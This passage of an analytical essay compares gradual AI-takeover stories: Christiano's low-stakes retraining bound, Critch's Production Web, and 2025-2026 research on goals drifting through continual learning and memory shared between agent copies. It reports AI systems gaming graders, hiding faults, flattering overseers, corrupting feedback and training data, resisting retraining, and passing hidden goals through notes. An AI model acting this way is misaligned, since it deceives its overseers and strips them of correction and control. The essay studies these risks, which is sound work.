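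Adding raters reduces only the first term. If the raters are wrong by the same average amount in every round, *ω* grows in proportion to *K*, just as *εT* grows with *T*. The bakery could hire a second person to count the unsold loaves in every shop and still learn nothing about the customers who left. A system that treats faulty feedback as accurate can do much worse, with regret of order *ω*√*K*. For a million rounds and *ω* = 100, that is 100,000, while the unavoidable part is about 100.

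### What this means for the gradual stories

Retraining is good at removing errors of generalization, where a system learned something sensible that doesn't fit its new circumstances. The agents that went on collecting keys they couldn't use would presumably stop if their developers kept rewarding them for opening boxes in the new environment, since collecting useless keys wastes time.

Retraining can also repair some initial misalignment. If a system acts on a bad goal, it gets low scores under a good measure, and training changes it. A system that hides a bad goal has to keep making good decisions, which is all that the bound guarantees. It might be waiting for a chance to do great harm in a few moves, but in a low-stakes setting it never gets one. Freezing the systems in this setting would stop the repairs and make loss of control more likely.

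Retraining doesn't repair a faulty training signal, and the same mathematics suggests that good initial goals offer little protection against one. Suppose an aligned system gives up 0.02 points of measured score on every decision in order to do what people want. Over *T* decisions, its regret as measured by that signal grows as 0.02*T*. Successful online training keeps regret to order √*T*, so the system can't keep doing this forever. Training strong enough to correct bad initial goals with an accurate signal is therefore also strong enough to undo good ones if the signal is faulty.

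For neural networks this is again only an expectation. The honest financial adviser in the 2021 story could stay honest as long as no copy tried a fraud, although Christiano's low-stakes setup assumes that systems sometimes act at random to explore. The theorem is also about a system's decisions, not its goals. A system might start placing the orders that score best because its goals have drifted, or because it has worked out that its developers will otherwise retrain it.

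One commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that the problem of generalization moves from the system to the training signal. The system can adapt safely to each new domain only if somebody knows how to score it there. In the 2021 story, people lose this ability once they can no longer tell a good robot design from a bad one.

Christiano thought AI could do enormous harm even in a low-stakes situation. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days. If people there didn't understand what AI was doing, things could still get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand." This is close to Part I of his 2019 essay. Shah pointed out that the low-stakes setting also allows for a system that subtly changes its designers' preferences during training. The designers would then keep retraining it and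 approving of the results.

### One decision that cannot be undone

If a single decision can do as much harm as a million of the worst bread orders, *ρ* is 1 million instead of 1. The bound after 100 million decisions is then 10,000 per decision, which is too high to be a useful guarantee.

The value of *ρ* also has to hold in every situation the systems can bring about. Suppose ten controllers protect a power grid and any one of them can keep it running. Switching off the first does no harm, but switching off the tenth causes a blackout, so *ρ* has to be large enough to cover the harm from a blackout. In a 2018 discussion of Christiano's ideas, another participant made a related point about AI that does big things through many small decisions, arguing that voting among several copies can handle a few independent mistakes but fails if the copies make the same mistake. Part II's correlated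 failures are an extreme case of this problem.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual goal of online learning assumes that catastrophe is impossible. A learner that caused 1,000 catastrophes in a million decisions and 10,000 in 100 million would still satisfy a √*T* bound. They let the learner ask a mentor what to do, and require it to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor does. In general, a learner that asks less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But they found an algorithm that works if the mentor's policy is of a kind that an ordinary online learner could learn, and if an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

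A follow-up by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extends this to learners that must also earn a high reward. It illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell," in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner can't find out which is which on its own without risking permanently low reward, but it can ask for help.

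These results are encouraging for a surgical robot with an experienced surgeon standing by. They help less in the later stages of the gradual stories, where the people who would act as mentors can't tell which actions are safe. The algorithms also ask for help because their designers built them to, and a system with its own goals might not ask.

Developers can also construct a low-stakes setting deliberately. Buhl and colleagues sketch a plan in which an AI agent does research in an offline datacenter for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work. While the agent works, AI systems debate whether each action was right, and the developers use the results to retrain it. The agent then sends out a paper, and the developers reset the datacenter. The developers would have to show that sabotaging the research takes more bad actions than the agent could get away with in one run.

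As the paper notes, this training could make the agent more capable, and so let it do the same harm in fewer actions. Retraining would then raise the stakes, even though it relies on them being low. The paper says that early, carefully confined systems could plausibly be low-stakes, but that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably will not be.

### Feedback that is corrupt or late

In the warehouse example that Christiano gave Filan, deliveries go well or badly for some days or weeks, a record of the results reaches a datacenter, and a training run uses it perhaps months later. Christiano worried that a single system might fake its own data, and also that the AI systems in all the datacenters share an interest in good-looking data and could together permanently corrupt what comes in. The delay *k* in the bound would then be infinite, because the correction would never arrive.

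Honest feedback can also come too late. If the warehouse system makes 10,000 decisions a day and the feedback takes 90 days, *k* is 900,000. With *ρ* = 1, Christiano's formula allows up to 81 trillion decisions, or about 22 million years, before the loss falls to 0.1 per decision. The tighter formula allows up to 90 million decisions, or about 25 years. A real system could learn much faster than these upper bounds, but neither bound gives a government much reassurance about a technology that might transform its economy in five years.

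For some decisions, nobody finds out for years which option was best. Christiano acknowledged that developers therefore can't compute the real *U*, and settled for a system that does as well as an aligned one when judged by people's expectations at the time. Scoring decisions by forecasts reduces *k* to a manageable size. But the forecasts may be systematically wrong, in which case the shorter delay comes with a larger *ε*.

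### Training for X and getting almost X

The best-known objection to Christiano's reliance on retraining predates the essay. In the 2018 discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that Christiano often reasoned as if training for X produces X. Yudkowsky thought it produces something that mostly conforms to X but has "a bunch of weird squiggles." He had in mind adversarial examples, inputs that look typical but make a network fail badly. He also cited evolution, which selected humans for reproductive fitness but produced creatures that want many other things.

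Yudkowsky did not expect any reasonable amount of extra computing power to remove the squiggles. He also thought that a powerful system would keep running into them, because it searches for unusual plans, which lead to inputs unlike the training data.

Christiano agreed that a system will perform badly on strange inputs if its developers train it on normal ones and then stop. But if they keep training, the strange inputs the system produces become its next training data. Performance may drop whenever the inputs shift, though the total loss over time stays bounded. He thought all the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks keeping the loss bounded in practice.

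Christiano thought cases were harder to handle when even a few errors are too many, such as when a system fails by deciding that "now is the time to dismantle the mechanism" meant to correct it. In these cases he hoped for a wide safety margin. A system doesn't have to match people's intentions exactly to stay far from anything irreversible, and staying away might not be much harder than doing the task alone. He saw a more than one-in-three chance that alignment is the kind of problem whose solutions keep working as AI scales up, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90 percent confident that it isn't.

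Christiano's reply works well in a low-stakes setting, where a squiggle does little harm and then becomes training data. It doesn't show that high-stakes systems can avoid a single disastrous squiggle, and Christiano explicitly presented the safety margin as a hope.

*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* contains a later version of the objection, about the signal. The worry, which Cotra and Byrnes share, is that penalties teach a system to avoid only what its overseers can catch. Further retraining would not fix this, because it leaves alone the behavior that overseers miss. A perfect objective would miss nothing, so the question is whether developers could ever have an objective close enough to perfect.

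### Is the low-stakes problem solved?

Christiano thought one could roughly divide alignment into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes. A favorable reviewer of the essay later went much further, arguing that existing techniques were enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem. The reviewer added that, by Christiano's definition, this meant outer alignment was mostly solved too. As some evidence, the reviewer noted that many risk scenarios had come to rely more on deceptive systems that change the world abruptly.

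The comment doesn't cite experiments, and a change in which scenarios people write about is weak evidence. Its claim is more plausible for work that people can easily check, where developers can notice a fault and train it away in the next version. But the low-stakes problem also includes decisions that nobody can easily check. The Anthropic models in Redwood Research's 2026 essay left out the hardest-to-check parts of their tasks, even though little was at stake in any one task. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues still counted getting good enough human judgments among the hardest parts of their plan. They also couldn't reliably rule out that a system in training avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them.

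## Critch's Production Web: company objectives set early and kept in place by competition

Christiano's low-stakes argument relies on developers who keep retraining their systems. In Andrew Critch's Production Web story, which appeared about a week before Christiano's own 2021 story, the training that matters happens early, and after that mostly market competition keeps the companies' objectives in place. Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told the story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) to show how humanity could die out without any single person or machine being the cause.

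### From management software to a closed economy

Tech companies develop assistants that read a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff without them. Firms that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes even replaces chief executives.

The most automated firms negotiate fastest, and a small economy forms among those in materials, construction, real estate, utilities and manufacturing. Together they can operate without input from anyone else. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace most of these firms' workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

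Human-run banks are too slow for these firms, so the firms switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators without a useful paper trail. Courts don't stop them either, because antitrust policy is based on consumer welfare and consumers are getting plenty of cheap goods. Even the firms' board members can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity." By the time people know which it is, they depend on the companies' facilities and can't overcome the companies' defenses. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

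### Different steps, same ending

Critch labels this version 1a and describes two others, 1b and 1c, which also end in extinction. Companies automate management jobs first in 1a and engineering jobs first in 1b, where one of the companies later builds software that manages. In 1c, some banks automate themselves and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how this will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries have to relax their rules too or lose significance.

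Critch uses the differences to introduce the robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person not to go.

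In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch compares this pressure to a control loop because it keeps favoring faster production and eliminating slower production, including production by humans. He doesn't think of it as an agent with its own goals.

The shared ending of the three versions is weaker evidence than it might seem, because Critch wrote all three and each assumes that firms soon adopt whatever is most efficient. A commenter who greatly admired the post was not convinced by this assumption. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation.

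### Objectives from the early days

Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters, which developers trained to run businesses well "during the early days" of the boom in management software. One could loosely describe each company's objective as maximizing production.

The companies in the story pursue the same objectives when they fill the shops with cheap goods in the first years and when they drain the aquifers later. None of them starts with decent goals that drift in use. Their situation does change, because they eventually no longer need to keep people happy in order to produce.

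Part of the early days may have come after first deployment, though, since some firms were presumably already using the software while developers tuned it. Critch doesn't say whether the tuning used real business results, so deployment feedback may have helped form the objectives, but the story doesn't depend on such feedback changing them afterward.

The companies still need to keep learning how to do things. The engineering software upgrades the management software, and the companies get faster at making deals. This is clearest in story 1d, a fast version about automated organizations that broker deals in a new digital currency. Within a week, most of them discover that better bargaining algorithms would earn them more, so they buy computing power to experiment with new methods. By day 90, many can predict human institutions extremely reliably. They have become much better at bargaining,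 but Critch describes no change in what they bargain for.

An upgrade could accidentally change a company's objective, but a company that chooses upgrades by how well they serve its current objective would tend to keep that objective.

### The 2023 retelling

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of risks to society as a whole, retells the story. Training still sets the objectives early on, but in this version the software learns them by emulating the decisions of human business leaders. The objectives are a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status.

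This makes the initial misalignment harder to find. Software that has learned a chief executive's real priorities may be doing exactly what its first operator wants, but those priorities were safe only in an economy that needed people.

Critch and Russell also add an "inflection point" that the characters can hardly perceive, after which the world gradually changes so that the same companies do harm. They illustrate how dependence can develop with ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees. The ending is a little more hopeful than in the 2021 version because people might still manage to shut the companies down, though doing so would cause decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine.

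In another story in the same paper, continued learning does cause the harm. An email assistant gets positive feedback whenever a user sends the reply it suggests. Users rely on it more when they are nervous, so it learns to point out ways in which other people might take offense. Over the years, a large part of the population becomes anxious and distrustful. Freezing the assistant at release would have prevented this. Since Critch and Russell included retraining on users in this story, they probably left it out of the Production Web deliberately.

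### Firms that grow and firms that shrink

As in Part I of Christiano's 2019 essay, competition can change what an economy pursues even if no system in it changes. Suppose firms whose software never waits for a board's approval produce a tenth of all output and grow by 30 percent a year, while other firms grow by 10 percent. After 14 years, the firms that don't wait produce more than half of all output. Every firm still behaves as it did in the first year, but someone who looked only at the totals might conclude that companies had stopped listening to their boards.

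This is not drift, and it doesn't require learning, so freezing the software wouldn't stop it.

Freezing would stop other parts of the story. If the management software never improved after release and nobody built a successor, it would still spread, and firms that used it heavily would still win business. But people would go on doing the engineering and much of the physical work, and the companies couldn't operate without them. So the answer to the freezing test is no for the story as Critch tells it. If the freeze came a few years later, when software and robots could already do every job, the answer would be yes, because the companies' objectives would already be set and competition could keep them in place.

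### Would an aligned company behave differently?

In the comments on Critch's post, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that the story seemed to be about ordinary misalignment, since the management assistants don't serve the people who own them. Christiano, who would soon call every machine in his own 2021 story misaligned, agreed with her. He argued that an aligned firm could also automate fully, join the trading network and produce about as efficiently as possible, then use the proceeds for its shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. He asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening.

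Another commenter pointed out that firms today already maximize the value of their shares, which is different from benefiting shareholders, since a company can raise its share price by poisoning the town where its shareholders live.

Critch answered Christiano with a story about a board and its automated chief executive. At first they hold regular "alignment check-ins," in which the board corrects the executive's idea of what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop skipping the check-ins, but they fail to make a deal. Critch mentions antitrust law as one obstacle.

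In this story, people lose control partly because their systems get *less* feedback from deployment. Check-ins with the board do a similar job to retraining in the low-stakes argument, and competition removes them. The executive's decisions can then get worse without any change in its values, because its picture of what the board wants goes out of date.

Critch regarded alignment as a matter of degree and thought it unsafe to treat "nearly aligned" as "aligned." Multiplying 0.9999 by itself a million times gives almost 0, whereas 1 stays 1.

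Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment but thought this executive was very misaligned. He called a system that keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants "a paradigm example" of the problem. I think he is right about an executive that knows its decisions will eventually kill the board. Critch's case is better for an executive that can't foresee the combined effect of thousands of companies, but a system that runs a large company would have to be surprisingly bad at forecasting to miss this.

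### How much does caring about people cost?

Christiano also doubted that companies indifferent to people would win quickly enough to matter. Suppose one group saves 95 percent of its income and spends the rest on living well, while everyone else saves and reinvests 99 percent. He estimated that the group's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the share would fall by only about 31 percent, which helps his argument. A group that wants to keep humans alive and comfortable can apparently afford to do so for a very long time.

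On this view, the gap between 30 and 10 percent growth in the example above needs an explanation. Critch imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. One develops a subculture that cares more about efficiency and power. The subculture makes that culture more productive, so the rival has to allow something similar. Each step is too small to alarm regulators. The AI systems are loyal to the people who use them, but those people no longer care much about human survival.

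Christiano asked why the subculture would win. Critch drew on Wei Dai's suggestion that groups with uniform values coordinate more easily, and argued that the parts of each culture in charge of production would cooperate very well with one another. Christiano replied that the companies in the story compete for profit. A US manufacturer that gave its trade secrets to Chinese manufacturers would do worse than one that sold them, even if all the manufacturers valued production above everything. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, then left the disagreement for a future post. I think this is the weakest point in his case, because his story depends on the subculture having a large advantage and he never shows where it comes from.

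A commenter's example shows how nearly aligned systems could still do great harm together. Each system gives a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to controlling resources. To add some numbers, suppose 100 companies have these weights, and each company that joins a race for resources takes 10 units of resources from its rivals and does 1 unit of damage to human values. Joining changes a company's own weighted score by 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = +0.1, so it joins whatever the others do. If all 100 join, the gains in resources cancel out and every company's score falls by 0.9 × 100 = 90.

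An enforceable agreement would prevent this race. Better alignment would too, because a company that cared only about human values would lose by joining. But a company perfectly loyal to its owner would still join if each owner kept the 10 units and suffered only a hundredth of the damage.

Carl Shulman thought owners and governments would then make the agreement, since honest AI advisers would tell them that the race was going to kill them too. A handful of powers, mainly the United States, its allies and China, could force companies to slow down, and would have about as much reason to do so as they have had to avoid nuclear war. Shulman conceded that the US and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance of extinction this century through such a race between cultures at 10 percent or more, and the chance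 through a takeover by a single AI system at about 3 percent at most.

On the aligned-start test, Critch would therefore say that people could well lose control, while Christiano and Shulman would say that people mostly wouldn't. Even if Critch is right, losing control wouldn't require drift, because the systems could stay loyal to their owners throughout.

### Which remedy would be enough?

In his post, Critch recommends both giving every AI system strong preferences against marginalizing or killing humans, and reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level while setting up more cooperative ways for companies to interact. He calls these remedies complementary and "arguably necessary." In the comments, he said that new researchers would do more good by working on bargaining and cooperation, since companies already have commercial reasons to make their systems do what the companies want.

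Christiano thought intent alignment would be enough to prevent the Production Web, though not every danger from AI. He was less confident in commercial incentives, because companies may be satisfied with a misaligned system that pleases the board and passes its audits. He also wanted better coordination, but expected more from helping existing people and institutions coordinate than from Critch's preferred technical research on groups of AI agents.

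Rohin Shah thought the story depends on failures of both coordination and alignment, and would stop being plausible if people largely fixed either one. Critch agreed. So their practical disagreement was mostly about which one the next researcher should work on, and Shah thought researchers' own interests should usually decide this.

In the 2023 paper, Critch and Russell propose that governments regulate algorithms somewhat as they regulate food and drugs. They also want an institution to monitor the whole "algorithmic economy" and assess whether humanity can still shut it down or redirect it. Audits of individual companies would not be enough, because there may be no single company that is responsible for the harm or even able to notice it.

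### When the owners don't mind

Later, Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, described a version that doesn't require misaligned AI, since the AI systems may be perfectly obedient to their users. He expected between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate an economy that gradually stops serving humans, and to gain power by doing so until they die too. Critch gave this gradual extinction a probability of about 50 percent, on top of a 35 percent chance that humanity dies out after losing control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities.

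These numbers are personal forecasts, based partly on Critch's impression, from talking to hundreds of colleagues, that between 1 and 10 percent of AI developers would accept human extinction in the service of other goals. But the scenario passes the aligned-start test more clearly than any other so far, because the systems do what their operators want and humanity still loses control. The same would happen with frozen systems, provided they could already run the economy. Critch proposes protecting industries that serve people rather than machines, such as health care, agriculture and education, and he co-founded a healthcare company partly for this reason.

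Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a similar story in which robots gain legal rights and eventually outnumber humans as consumers and voters. Solar panels replace farms because they are more profitable, and most of the remaining people starve. The only training in the story teaches some robots to argue that they are sentient. The paper lists *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as related work. That account focuses on institutions and describes humanity slowly losing control of its politics, economy and culture.

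## Accounts from 2025 and 2026 in which deployment itself changes the goals

Several accounts from 2025 and 2026 depend on an AI's goals changing during deployment. Christiano's and Cotra's stories leave room for such drift but don't depend on it, and in Critch's stories, companies keep their early objectives while the economy around them changes. The 2025 and 2026 accounts concern language-model agents that keep learning while they work, which researchers call continual learning. Such an agent could have acceptable goals at release and different ones a few months later. The 2025 scenario forecast *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, includes an agent whose developers update its weights every day.

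*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (Subramani, Arike and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an agent's goals could change. The agent may train on workplace tasks that nobody selected for safety. It may revise its values as it reflects on them. Values may also pass from one copy of the agent to another through a shared memory or shared weight updates.

### Learning from the job

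Before release, developers choose what a model trains on. They can remove tasks that reward cheating or conflict with the principles they want the model to follow, and mix in enough examples of good conduct that the model keeps following those principles. An agent that learns well on the job might do most of its learning after release, on tasks its customers chose. Subramani and colleagues compare this to another round of training with a different objective, doing well at whatever job the agent has.

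Some jobs reward bad habits. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulating others. The post also cites a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues, who trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs that an AI had written it.

Suppose a law firm has an agent that drafts contracts and fills in the lawyers' time sheets. The partners correct time sheets that look too short but rarely ones that look too long, so the agent learns to round up. Much as with the grocery's pricing system, a faulty signal gradually spoils good goals, but here the agent's developer has never seen the signal, because the law firm supplies it. The habit may also spread beyond time sheets, since training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Researchers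 call this emergent misalignment, and nobody can yet reliably predict when it will happen.

### An agent with second thoughts

An agent's values could also change without any bad feedback. Richard Ngo uses the term value systematization for an agent coming to see its values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mostly about maximizing welfare. Many people would welcome some of the results, such as more concern for animals. But someone who cared only about preventing suffering might conclude that it would be good to kill everyone.

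Subramani and colleagues argue that an agent working toward a goal will at least learn to question its subgoals, because it will sometimes have to ask whether an intermediate step is worth taking. It could then come to question its main goals as well if being helpful conflicts with being honest, or if it faces a situation so unfamiliar that people have no clear preferences about it. Developers may also ask for reflection, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, where it hopes that Claude will endorse its core values after thinking them through.

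New beliefs about the world could have the same effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit came to believe that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity. He inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future welfare and not at all about other people's. An agent that values the welfare of conscious beings might decide that consciousness doesn't exist. It might then keep caring about the same beings, find something else to value, or conclude that nothing matters.

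Until recently, whatever a model concluded in a chat was lost when the chat ended. An agent with a memory can save its conclusions, and other copies may read them. The law firm's agent might notice that it is supposed to be both honest with clients and loyal to the firm, and decide that honesty matters only when it serves the firm. That decision would affect much more than time sheets, even though nobody had rewarded it.

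Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several other researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a companion post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, they take seriously the counterarguments that agents may reflect only on their strategies, or that alignment training may give them good enough goals that reflection never changes much. The post suggests experiments that could help, such as telling a model trained only on old texts about a later philosophical breakthrough and seeing what it infers. For now, the case for this route rests mostly on analogies with human philosophers, who are unusual among humans in how far they let arguments change their values.

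### Passing values to other copies

AI models have so far influenced other copies of themselves mostly through people. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to bring them back in new chats and to share the prompts that produce them. Agents that learn on the job will probably have more direct ways to influence each other, because it would be inefficient for each copy to learn everything separately.

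Alex Mallen gave an example of the danger in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). An AI sometimes realizes that it dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually does something minor about this, but occasionally it writes a note in a memory that humans can't read, to make later copies care more about AI welfare. After enough notes, later copies might care enough to try to take power over the company, for example by secretly corrupting the training data of future models.

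Mallen argues that a copy that wants lasting influence has a reason to give later copies the same values, because those copies will then work toward the same ends, while a copy that only wants to finish today's task has no such reason. So the values most likely to spread are those that involve long-term influence, and Mallen thinks many of these are dangerous.

The rarity of such a copy may not help much, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose only one session in 10,000 produces a note of this kind. If each session that adopts the goal passes it on to an average of 1.5 later sessions, a single note leads to more than 3,000 new sessions in the twentieth round of copying. If the average is only 0.9, the goal reaches about ten sessions in total before dying out. The outcome depends mostly on whether the average is above or below one, and a copy that aims to preserve its values will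 try to raise it.

Some kinds of learning don't provide such a channel. If humans score an agent's work and developers train it on the scores, the humans decide what to reinforce, and the agent can't simply write its values into the weights. Mallen notes that an agent would already have to be gaming its training, and perhaps coordinating with other copies of itself, to use the updates this way.

### Would cheating spread first?

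A commenter on Mallen's essay who expected selection among memories to be mild concluded that if training hasn't produced a power-seeking system, the weaker selection in deployment probably won't either. The faults most likely to spread are those that training has already produced, such as sloppy work and cheating. Long-term goals are also at a disadvantage, because a memory whose selection depends on a review six months later can go through only about two rounds of selection a year, while memories that help with today's task go through many.

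Mallen replied that he expects dangerous goals to come from an unusually ambitious task or from reflection, not to arise because selection favors them. He also pointed out that a training exercise has almost no effect on the world after it ends, while a real project continues and later versions of the agent will work on it. Suppose an agent has to make progress on methods for supervising AI and notices that it could score well by cheating. If it does honest work, training may replace it with a version that cheats. An agent that cares about the project therefore has a reason to protect its current goals from training, even if those goals are good.

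The commenter agreed that thinking about long-term consequences comes more naturally in deployment, but doubted that text memories could turn current models into schemers. The weights stay the same, and the commenter didn't think even a deliberate search would find a text with that effect.

Evidence from 2026 mostly fits the commenter's prediction about what spreads first. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, described a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 mathematical problems. After 57 minutes, they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through their shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure. Nobody had planted the trick, so this is a natural example of bad behavior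 spreading among agents. But the trick was a shortcut to a good score, and it could spread without any agent seeking lasting influence.

Other researchers have planted goals in AI agents to see whether the goals would spread. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, gave one of six coding agents a cause to promote and let it send messages to the others. A love of whales spread easily among agents running a small Claude model, and they began planning a project to preserve whale sounds. The idea that AI should dominate humans took hold in some models, such as Gemini 3 Flash, but not in Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to such ideas. *Mind Viruses* concludes that they are "a real but currently limited threat."

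*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, October 2026) reported that when a misaligned agent left a goal in memory, a later, aligned agent acted on it in 58 percent of runs. The rate was 18 percent when the first agent's instructions described only its values, and zero when it had ordinary instructions. The researchers had searched for instructions that would produce the effect, so the results show that a goal can pass through memory but don't measure how often this would happen in normal use.

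Both experiments better support the part of Mallen's argument about goals spreading than the part in which some copy has to acquire the goal by itself. It is also unclear how deeply the later agents adopted what they read. *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals* (2026), written by a researcher working with the UK's AI Security Institute, reports preliminary evidence that advanced models sometimes continue misbehavior already under way in the record of their work. The post discusses how much of this is role-play, since models readily stay in a character that the conversation has established. People could in principle monitor the files and messages through which goals have to travel, which the post gives as a reason for optimism, but in practice nobody monitors all of them.

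### From good scores to longer-term goals

Mallen's 2025 example starts with an AI that is already committed to a cause. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) starts with an AI more like current models, which often cheat or hide problems to score well. Mallen calls AIs with such motives fitness-seekers. The simplest kind cares only about its score on the current task.

At first, this makes them fairly safe. Humans can easily give them what they want, and different copies have no common goal. One copy would report another for misconduct if this earned it a higher score. But Mallen thinks such motives may not last, because a single copy could start pursuing an ambitious long-term goal and persuade others to adopt it.

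He suggests several ways this could begin. It might happen by chance, since it may only need to happen once. A very ambitious assignment might give an agent a reason to seek large effects on the world, particularly if it can't succeed honestly. An agent that hides one mistake may have to hide the evidence of the cover-up too, and so have more and more to lose if people find out.

The most distinctive possibility is that an agent that learned in training to seek high scores sees clear evidence after release that nobody is scoring its work. It might act as if it could still be in training, fall back on other motives, or ask itself what it really wants. Mallen thinks the answer to that question could be very hard to predict. In the same situation, Cotra's Alex might lose its reason to take over. The two outcomes are compatible if the agent's goal stays fixed in Cotra's case and changes in Mallen's.

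Once both kinds of goal are present, Mallen expects the ambitious one to win. An agent that wants a high score today has little reason to preserve that motive in later copies, while an agent with a long-term project benefits from every copy it recruits. He compares this to when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, often called itself MechaHitler on X. That was a real case of a strange trait spreading during deployment, but it was public and embarrassing, whereas a dangerous goal would have to spread unnoticed.

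In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), Mallen calls such spread the most plausible near-term way for AI systems to become consistently hostile to their developers. A system that was hostile from the start would have to hide its hostility through most of its training and testing, but a dangerous goal that spreads during deployment might not exist until after those stages. He still considers this "quite unlikely right now," because current models are too unreliable and too bad at stealth and long-term planning.

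### Readable notes and opaque updates

The danger depends on how an agent learns. Subramani and colleagues distinguish bounded updates, which keep the agent fairly close to the version its developers tested, from unbounded ones, which can take it arbitrarily far from it. They also distinguish legible updates, such as notes in plain English, from opaque ones, such as most changes to the weights. Both distinctions are matters of degree, but every route is much more dangerous when updates are unbounded and opaque. Someone could find and delete the law firm agent's conclusion about honesty if it were in a text file, but probably not if it were in the weights.

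One disadvantage of text is that an agent whose personality and experience are all in a few files can copy them to start new agents, without stealing any weights. The authors still worry more about opaque memories that many copies share.

They consider it somewhat unlikely that AI companies will publicly release agents whose updates are unbounded and opaque, especially if agents that keep notes can do most office work. But other developers may release such agents openly, and companies might then follow if their own agents were much less capable. Some work may also require changes to the weights. Steven Byrnes argues that an agent that kept all its new knowledge in notes could not invent one new field after another, as humanity has done. Companies might therefore keep their most changeable agents in-house for the hardest research and sell frozen snapshots of them. In-house use still counts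 as deployment under the two tests, and the agents most likely to drift would then be working on the next ones.

Continual learning could also make alignment easier. Developers could quickly retrain an agent that misbehaves in a situation they didn't foresee, much as in Christiano's low-stakes argument. They could also train it briefly in good character every day. Notes in plain language would give monitors more to read, and an honest agent with a good memory could better explain what it did last month. But methods that teach an agent new skills efficiently might not be equally good at teaching it values.

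Mallen adds that in his scenario, most copies start out on the developers' side and can help look for suspicious memories. This help may stop once a bad idea has spread widely, because a copy that reads the idea and agrees with it may not report it. Developers can nearly always reset the agent to its original state. They could also keep several separate memories, or have a copy with no memory monitor the others.

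### If only the weights stop changing

These accounts depend largely on learning that continues after first deployment. An agent that retains nothing from deployment can't pick up habits at work, save its reflections or read another copy's notes. The answer to the freezing test is therefore no, unless the agent was already capable and misaligned enough at release to take control. Mallen thinks vastly superhuman fitness-seekers probably would meet that condition, since taking over might be the most reliable way to secure even a modest goal.

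Developers are much more likely to freeze only the weights, which doesn't stop drift through memory. Even a model with no memory can be affected by its input. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that narrow examples in a model's input can make it broadly misaligned without any training. Copies of a model also leave each other code and documents. A capable agent that broke into its developer's systems might even edit the instructions that other copies receive.

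When an agent acts on a bad note in its memory, the agent as a whole pursues a different goal, and people depend on the whole agent, including its memory. The model itself may not have changed its goals. If deleting the note restores the old behavior, it is reasonable to say that the model only mistook the note for a legitimate instruction. Whether the change is in the memory or the model mainly affects how hard it is to repair.

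| Account | Lost if all learning stops? | Can goals still change if only the weights stop? | Lost after an aligned start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from the job | No | Yes, through notes, but probably less | Yes, if the job rewards bad behavior and the updates are strong enough |
| Reflection | No | Yes, if the agent can save its conclusions | Yes, if reflection leads somewhere dangerous |
| Spread between copies | No | Yes, through memory and shared files | Possibly; some copy has to acquire the goal first |
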